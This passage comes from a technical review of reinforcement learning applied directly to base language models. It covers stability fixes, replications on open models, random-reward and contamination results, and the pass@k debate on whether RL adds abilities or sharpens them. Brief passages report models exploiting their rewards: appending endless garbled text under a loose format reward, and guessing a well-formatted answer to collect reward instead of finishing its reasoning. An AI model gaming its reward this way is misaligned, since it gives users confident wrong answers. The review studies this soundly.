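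Runs without this correction collapsed within about 800 updates. An existing remedy, IcePop, delayed the collapse until about update 2,700, while the run with the correction stayed stable. Removing the KL penalty also caused a collapse, which is a little surprising because the penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's.

An early version of the format reward did not require the response to end after the answer, and the model began adding endless garbled text while its reward stagnated. Requiring an end marker fixed this.

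Tang and colleagues ran all these tests on the 104-billion-parameter model to save computation. Their claim that the same few changes kept the trillion-parameter run stable is therefore a plausible extrapolation. The KL result applies only to RL from the raw base model, since the later phases did not use the KL penalty.

### Discovery, then sharpening

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1 and pass@1024 during direct RL. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They suggest that training begins with *discovery*, in which the model becomes able to solve new problems, and then moves to *sharpening*. Researchers usually contrast these two effects, but here direct RL seems to produce both.

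The later part of this account is well supported, at least for this run, but "discovery" is harder to justify. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, its pass@1024 is about 10%. If training raises the success rate to once in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to 64%. On the graph this would look like discovery, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Some early attempts may also have failed because the model reached the length limit before finishing, not because it got the mathematics wrong.

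The plateau is ambiguous for a different reason. Pass@1024 cannot exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off near 100% may only mean that few unsolved problems remain in the test. Tang and colleagues do not discuss how close to 100% the curve was. They write that pre-training sets a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve, but they do not test this in any of their experiments. The wider dispute over sharpening depends on studies of many more models.

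### Judging the reasoning

Tang and colleagues wanted reasoning that people could follow, and they report that Ring's was easier to follow than that of four other recent models: GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. For each of 90 AIME problems, a language model compared Ring's solution with another model's, in random order, and picked the more comprehensible one. The criteria were that steps follow from each other, reasons are stated and no facts are invented. Against each of the four models, Ring's solution was picked in most comparisons.

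No human readers took part, so the result measures only clarity to a language model. It is also weak evidence about RL, because the researchers had used self-distillation to remove redundant passages. On problems that all five models solved, Ring used less than half as many tokens as any of the others. The researchers did not compare Ring with R1-Zero, or compare Ring's reasoning before and after self-distillation.

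According to the Ring-2.5-1T-Zero report, the trillion-parameter model began to use numbered steps, check its results and try alternative methods without any reward for doing so. The smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward for structure and checking. If this difference holds up in other runs, it would be an advantage of scale.

The model also had less welcome habits, such as writing that it might have "a brain fart" or would "wing it". It tended to stop reasoning and guess after writing a great deal, which Tang and colleagues call *context anxiety*. When asked how many triangles appear in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn, it wrote that it would make an educated guess and answered 20. The correct number is 110, because each pair of one horizontal and one vertical line, from the 11 of each, forms a triangle with the diagonal unless the two lines meet on it. The model guessed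 because a well-formatted guess always earned the format reward and sometimes the accuracy reward, while a response that reached the length limit earned nothing.

### How much "zero" leaves out

R1-Zero had no SFT before or during RL, so its training was direct RL in the strict sense. Only the first phase of Ring's training meets that definition. Ring's self-distillation closely resembles STaR, and therefore RL, and no person wrote its demonstrations. But the researchers also selected for short answers, which the accuracy reward did not favor. Ring's score from direct RL alone is therefore 84.2%, and its 92.5% score came from RL, then SFT, then more RL.

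Both teams also relied on known answers. Tang and colleagues write that they used no human-annotated data, meaning that nobody supplied the reasoning, but each maths question still came with a reference answer. Later in training, the questions became too hard for simple matching rules, so a separate model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, compared Ring's answers with the references. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, so Ring's training indirectly included, through the reward, some of the supervision it had left out.

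DeepSeek says in its supplement that it pre-trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The corpus also included a great deal of maths and code, and with it "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek credits this material with enabling the base model to propose plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. The base model therefore acquired the coverage that the theory requires through imitation.

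Tang and colleagues say much less about the corpus behind Ling-2.5. They suspect that Ring's slang came from internet forums, and they write that RL cannot supply a technique missing from the pre-training data. They do not report how much worked reasoning that data contained, and their results table has no row for the base model.

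## Replications on open base models

After R1-Zero, many researchers tried RL directly on base models whose weights anyone can download. Most used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and others used Meta's Llama, Mistral or OLMo. These models are far smaller than DeepSeek's, so one team could train several of them, or train the same one repeatedly, changing one thing each time.

### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* covers ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran GRPO on about 8,000 questions per model from two public sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH. A correct final answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. The table gives scores before and after RL, in percent:

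| Base model | Average of six maths tests | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 |
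| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 |

Every model's average score rose, by between 9 and 22 points. Only Mistral-7B's gain is doubtful. Two thirds of it came from GSM8K, and many of the model's responses were gibberish that mixed several languages and ran to the length limit.

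The researchers matched the difficulty of the questions to each model, so the recipe varied slightly across the ten. When trained on the hardest questions, Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did worst when trained on the easiest questions. Both results are expected with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed.

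A strict format rule also hurt training. In one test, the researchers gave any response a reward of −1 if it did not put its final answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B often left out the box at first, so many of its correct answers received −1, and training collapsed. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which used the box from the start, did worse later in training. DeepSeek and Ring both rewarded format successfully, but their base models were much larger.

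RL on maths did little to turn these models into assistants. All ten scored higher on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, but the best score was only 31.2%.

### Fine-tuning before RL

The same researchers tested how SFT affects later RL. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B for different numbers of updates on OpenHermes-2.5, a general set of requests and answers, and then ran the same RL on each version.

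| SFT updates before RL | 0 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maths score after RL (%) | 49.6 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 34.0 |

Twenty SFT updates, or about 10,000 examples, lowered the score by five points. A second test used 15,000 short maths solutions instead. These gave the model a much better start, but the version without SFT overtook it during RL and checked its own work more often.

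This is some of the best evidence for skipping SFT, because the base model, the questions and the RL method stayed the same. However, the demonstrations contained only short reasoning, so they taught the model to answer briefly, which is the opposite of what RL then rewarded. The experiment did not test long solutions like those in DeepSeek's cold-start data. RL also ran for only 100 updates, which may be too few for the fine-tuned versions to catch up.

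### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the KL penalty

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, applied direct RL to Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and released their code, data and weights. They used PPO, with its separate value model, and set its parameters so that the advantage of each token is

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction before that token. If the prediction is 0.3 early in a response that turns out to be correct, the next token gets an advantage of 0.7. If it has risen to 0.9 near the end, the next token gets 0.1. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. The reward checked only the answer, and the models soon learned the required format anyway, because the checker could not find an answer outside its tags.

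DeepSeek had also run direct RL on Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek's 32B run | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 55.0% | 55.5% |

Hu and colleagues' replication matched DeepSeek's run, which is impressive for an open project. They call their results superior, but the difference on AIME is a third of one question.

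They also report needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's 32B run, but each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek also used 512 per step for its 32B run, the replication generated more rollouts in total, about 9.8 million compared with about 6 million.

Hu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. When they tested one on the 7B model, either by adding it to the loss or by subtracting it from the reward, the model learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that removing even a tiny KL penalty made training collapse in Ring.

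The two set-ups differ in several ways that could matter. Ring's test used a method without a value model and a 104-billion-parameter base model that seldom wrote out its reasoning, whereas Qwen2.5 models answer questions readily from the start. Hu and colleagues also made only one policy update per batch of rollouts, so the model never trained on samples from an older version of itself. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. The penalty looks unnecessary for Qwen2.5 at these sizes, but there is little basis yet for a general rule.

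### What the prompt template hides

A large gain from RL can partly reflect a badly measured starting point. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek's template, with Qwen's own template and with no template. Their starting scores differed widely, but all three reached about 40% when trained on a suitable set of questions. The wrong template had suppressed an ability the model already had, and RL restored it.

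With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K gave the best final score, nearly double the model's original score, even though these school problems are much easier than the test questions. With DeepSeek's template, which suited the model badly, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. So when the template fits, RL seems mostly to reinforce reasoning that the model can already do.

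The apparent gain from RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on the baseline. The base model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's template and 69.0% with no template. It reached 80.2% after RL in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which would be a gain of about 30 points over the lower baseline but 11 over the higher one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that RL should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as putting worked examples in the prompt.

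### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues also gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained with RL to produce R1-Zero. The base model already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, so RL made the famous "aha moment" more frequent but did not create it. R1-Zero's reflective responses were not reliably more accurate.

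Before reinforcement learning, other base models checked and corrected their work less often than Qwen2.5 models did. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to identify four behaviors in responses to olympiad-style problems, including checking a result and backtracking from an error. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50% during training. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B also showed large increases, while Qwen2.5-7B and 32B hardly changed because they showed these behaviors from the start.

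Counting words such as "wait" would have missed the increase in DeepSeek-Math-7B, which checked its work without using them. GPT-4o's judgements are also imperfect, because it was prompted to look actively for good behaviors and longer responses give it more to find, but a rise from near zero to half of all responses is too large to dismiss.

### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO's division by length, which Liu and colleagues criticized, makes the penalty per token much smaller in long wrong answers. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 0.00058 in one of 1,000. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

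Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, made wrong answers much shorter on Qwen2.5-1.5B without lowering accuracy. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote more than models trained only on correct ones, which is separate evidence that the wrong answers cause the extra length.

PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, do. This division may therefore have caused some of the growth in response length that Hu and colleagues report. It is unlikely to explain all of the growth, since *SimpleRL-Zoo* used a corrected version of GRPO and responses still grew in nine of the ten models.

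### Random rewards

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the result that most complicates the replications. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because the advantages are unrelated to the responses. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%, the rule typically ignores further pushes in the same direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rule never blocks upward pushes on this token, but it does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68. Random updates therefore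 tend to make likely tokens more likely. This can only happen when training makes several updates on one batch, because with a single update no probability has moved before the batch is used up.

On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason by writing Python code, and this became more common during training. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama almost never writes code when it reasons, so tendencies other than writing code must be able to produce the effect.

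### Leaked test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, and it correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's exact completion rate was zero.

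This is strong evidence that the test questions were in Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the questions it used for RL do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but that does not address the test questions.

To see what RL does without leaks, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until its average score was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at five steps and smaller ones at ten. When wrong answers were rewarded, the model's performance quickly collapsed.

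Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. Their results also support a simpler partial explanation, that much of the apparent learning was recovery from the wrong prompt. On MATH-500, random rewards brought the model roughly to the score it already had without a template. Long arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in ways other than being free of leaks, and habits that help with competition problems may not help there. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, regards the cause as unsettled and cites a study that found the clipping effect too small to matter.

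### A control on Olmo 3

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, suits this test better because its developers removed overlaps between its training data and the test questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that direct RL, which the developers call RL-Zero, strongly increased the reward in each of several domains. When they repeated the training with random rewards as a control, scores did not improve.

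The developers take this as evidence that their decontamination worked, but the evidence is weak because OLMo 2 had not gained from random rewards either. The control is more useful for interpreting the main result. Since random rewards did nothing, the gains from correct rewards probably did not come from recalling answers or adapting to the template.

But leakage cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. They trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the rollouts came from the mid-training version, that version gained 13.7 points on average, while the pre-training version gained 2.9.

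One run rose strikingly, from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16, and its group gained only 4.5 points on average. A developer could not identify that run without checking the answers. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so it presumably became more consistent at responding to the instruction.

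### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues directly tested how much RL depends on what a model can already do. The task was to produce a particular 14-word film quotation. Before RL, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to make it almost impossible.

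| Model | Starting point | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | lowered | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | unchanged | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | unchanged | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | unchanged | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | unchanged | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The same model went from complete success to complete failure when its starting probability of producing the quotation was lowered from 3.52% to zero, as the theory of coverage predicts. Despite its size, the largest model failed because it never produced the quotation.

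These results also help explain why SFT did harm in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. SFT made RL work here because it demonstrated exactly the behavior that was rewarded, whereas in *SimpleRL-Zoo* it demonstrated short answers when long ones were more likely to be correct.

Partial credit can make up for a low starting probability. With a reward for getting closer to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer counted, but to 92.2% when a judge model also rewarded five intermediate steps. Qwen3-8B started at 0.00% and stayed there even with partial credit, so Clay and colleagues go too far in concluding that RL can teach behavior with almost no support in the base model. In the AIME experiment, the judge also rewarded steps already known to lead to the answer, which gave the model much of the information a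 demonstration would have.

### Preparing Llama for RL

A model's starting score does not fully predict how it will respond to reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo 2 that each solved 3.5% of the study's arithmetic problems before this training. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one version and 55% from the other.

More training on suitable text before RL can make RL more effective. Liu and colleagues found that RL barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, but improved it much more after they continued its pre-training on mathematical web pages and then on questions joined to their answers. *OctoThinker* develops this into a two-stage mid-training procedure for Llama. The first stage steadily builds mathematical ability. In the second, the researchers lower the learning rate and split the model into several branches, each trained on a different mixture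 of data to give it a different style of reasoning. This mid-training made Llama better at maths both before and after RL. In early tests for Olmo 3, the mid-training data also determined whether responses grew longer during RL.

Direct RL with correct rewards works in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo families, as long as the model sometimes gets a reward. The size of the gain and the amount of new reflection depend heavily on the earlier training data. Large gains from random rewards have appeared mostly in Qwen models on old tests, and most of the evidence against using a KL penalty also comes from Qwen models. Both findings need testing on other base models before anyone treats them as general facts about RL.

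## Repeated sampling: new abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether RL expands the set of problems a model can solve or only improves its choice among answers it could already give. To test this, they sample hundreds or thousands of answers per question from the model before and after RL and compare pass@k.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0%.

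| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

RL more than doubles the score for a single attempt, but the base model overtakes the RL model at five attempts because it can still sometimes solve the second problem. The curves can cross even if RL leaves both problems solvable. If RL had lowered the success rate on the second problem to 1% instead of 0%, the base model would lead by 98% to 74% at 64 attempts, though both curves would eventually approach 100%.

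### Where base models overtake

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. For maths, they used six models trained with direct RL: the *SimpleRL-Zoo* versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus two other Qwen models. They drew 128 to 1,024 answers per question on six benchmarks.

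The RL models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Tests on code and on maths with images gave the same pattern, but those runs started from fine-tuned or distilled models, so they are not evidence about direct RL.

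Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed it over time, here on questions held out from training:

| RL updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 updates, while pass@256 hardly changed. After that, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the held-out score rose by only three points. This looks like overfitting to a training set of 2,000 questions, so some of the later drop in pass@256 may be due to the small dataset rather than RL itself. In Ring's much larger run, pass@1024 rose before it levelled off.

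The paper's boldest claim is that the base models already contain all the RL models' reasoning paths. The direct evidence for this is thin. The researchers sampled 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned a high probability to the RL model's answers.

They also compared RL with distillation. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions, and this distilled model beat the base model at every k, unlike the RL model. But the distilled model and the RL model had learned from different questions.

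Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison in *The Invisible Leash?*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and, separately, with direct RL. On Minerva, the RL model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. Compared with the base model, SFT kept or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while RL lowered it on four. However, SFT had the advantage of training on worked solutions.

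### What pass@k measures badly

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. At large k, a base model may therefore get credit for lucky guesses, while an RL model that settles on one answer makes fewer different guesses and benefits less from luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair test should check the reasoning as well as the answer. They also argue that RL on final answers favors correct reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

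Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read the solutions to questions that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such questions, and the RL model for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. They also dropped the 12 AIME questions that seemed easiest to guess, and the curves still crossed. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, although the hand check covered very few questions.

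The sampling *temperature*, $T$, also affects pass@k. Each token's probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and rescaled, so a temperature below 1 favors likely tokens. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both models. If a problem depends on a single choice where the right token has a probability of 10%, that temperature cuts it to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts falls from 97% to 56%. A higher temperature might help a base model, but above 1.0 its text became less coherent and its scores dropped. When the researchers raised the RL model's temperature until its tokens were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

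A model's token choices can become more random while its answers become less varied, though. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of a 32B model before and after RL, where higher entropy means that probability is more spread out. The average entropy of its next-token choices rose from 0.18 to 0.29, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

The third weakness is that k is finite. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Solutions rarer than that would look new once RL had reinforced them, which may explain some of Ring's apparent discoveries. For the same reason, a model that seems unable to solve a problem after RL may still be able to solve it, but less often than before.

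How much a loss at large k matters depends on how the model is used. It matters to someone with a proof checker, who can sample 1,000 answers and keep one that passes. Most users read only one answer, so raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% helps them a great deal, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

### Longer training on more kinds of task

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) challenged the sharpening view. It argued that sharpening shows up mainly in domains where the base model is already well trained, and reported that prolonged RL on varied tasks produced a model that solved problems the starting model never solved. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned long reasoning from R1's solutions, so the result concerns RL after distillation.

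*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same series of models, describes training on about 136,000 tasks in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. When progress stalled, the researchers reset the KL penalty's reference model, as DeepSeek had done at regular intervals with R1-Zero. Average scores rose by about 15 points in maths and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box instead of the tags the prompt specified.

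Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, then retested two ProRL models with far more samples, up to 16,384 per question on some puzzles. For the second version, the 3,404 questions divided as follows:

| | Solved after RL | Not solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved before RL** | 2,388 | 175 |
| **Not solved before RL** | 48 | 793 |

After RL, the model could no longer solve 175 questions that the starting model could, and it could solve 48 that the starting model could not. This is a clear net loss, but the starting model had many more solved questions to lose than unsolved ones to gain. The rates were similar: the model lost 6.8% of the questions the starting model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it could not.

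Results varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised success at one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, which is pure sharpening. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first ProRL model led by 28% to 4% at one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024. On three other puzzles, it kept its lead up to the largest number of samples. These results support ProRL's claim of expansion for some tasks, but not for the run as a whole.

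### Combining skills learned separately

A model might know every step of a solution and still never combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to do so. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned, and used next-token training to teach it invented string-transforming functions one at a time. They then used RL to reward correct answers to problems that apply one function to the output of another.

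The model learned to solve pairs it had not seen, and also chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's single steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that the earlier pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well and so leaves few problems unsolved.

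Other experiments support the point about single skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often scored above 69% on individual maths skills after RL, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

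*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's result. After SFT on separate skills, RL on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the SFT data had included some two-part problems. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan's team began RL with only two functions, where a model is much more likely to succeed by chance than in a chain of three to five.

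Combining skills also seems to have limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before RL, it solved almost none of the problems that combined skills in unseen ways, such as a rotating box that also moves. After RL, it solved 60% to 70% of some of these combinations, but its success rate on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths, stayed near zero.

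None of these results comes from an ordinary base model. The closest is *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which pre-trained a small transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied RL with a reward for the final answer only. The trained model solved held-out problems that the pre-trained one rarely solved even with far more samples. Direct RL therefore expanded what the model could solve, but in a toy setting where pre-training had covered exactly the right steps.

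Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined which combinations of skills a model learns, which can't be seen from an average pass@k. Their task was Countdown, where the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model trained with RL alone first mastered balanced expressions, like $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, but stayed weak on those that nest to the right, like $a-(b-(c-d))$. The model could handle problems longer than those in its training data, and expressions with new shapes.

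### Changing only how answers are drawn

If RL mostly sharpens, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), and reached scores similar to those of RL without changing any weights or using a reward. The idea is to sample whole answers from the base model's distribution raised to a power and rescaled:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

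This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer starts with token *a* (probability 0.6) or *b* (0.4). Four equally likely endings can follow *a*, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.15. Only one ending can follow *b*, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of the first token makes the model choose *a* 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives $4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.09$ to *a* and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to *b*, so the model chooses *b* 64% of the time. The method favors openings that lead to one highly probable answer. It takes extra computation, because there are too many possible answers to sum over and the sampler has to approximate.

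Because the method starts from base models, its results are direct evidence that these models could already achieve much of RL's gain on such tests. But it works only where the model's most probable answers tend to be right. In the earlier example, the wrong answer A has probability 0.6, and the correct answers B and C have 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises A to 0.78, whereas a reward for correct answers would lower it.

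Shen and colleagues tested whether RL acts like such a power, using chess models that had first gone through SFT. If it did, a move's log-probability after RL would be a linear function of its log-probability before. The fitted slope increased during training, as sharpening predicts, but the line fitted only moderately well and the slope varied a lot between positions. On hard puzzles, RL strengthened some wrong favorites, but it also lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. A uniform power cannot lift moves into the top three because it never changes their order.

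### Predicting what RL will add

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes testing the model before RL to measure how often it produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step when told which step to take.

The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single and combined problems, then ran the same RL on each. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on combined problems:

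| Fine-tuning before RL | pass@1, before → after RL | pass@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed both operations perfectly but produced no complete solution for RL to reward. With 100 combined examples, RL raised both measures substantially, which counts as expansion under the usual definition. With 300, most of the gain was in pass@1, partly because pass@64 had little room to rise.

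Gemma-3-1B was only an apparent exception to the rule. After learning F and G separately, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. According to the training logs, the model could already solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, and those few successes were enough for RL to start from.

All of Qu's models had been through SFT, so the thresholds may not carry over to direct RL, where the evidence is mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that direct RL raised pass@32 as well as pass@1, but 32 attempts may be too few for the curves to cross. It also found that a base model's pass@k tracks its pass@k after RL, which supports Qu's first measure.

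The second measure is less reliable. One Qwen3 model had been trained on F by itself, but its training included G only in 300 combined examples. It scored 0% on G by itself but solved 0.3% of the combined problems, and RL raised that to 17.2%. Qu acknowledges that testing the steps separately has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what sampling complete solutions does.

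## Controlled experiments with models trained from scratch

Most of the base models in the pass@k studies came from companies that have not published their training data. When RL makes such a model solve a new type of problem, nobody outside the company can tell whether the pre-training corpus already contained worked solutions to such problems. Researchers who train their own base model know what it was trained on. They can also change one part of the corpus, train again, and see whether the effect of RL changes. However, the largest model in the from-scratch studies below has only 4 billion parameters, compared with a trillion for Ring.

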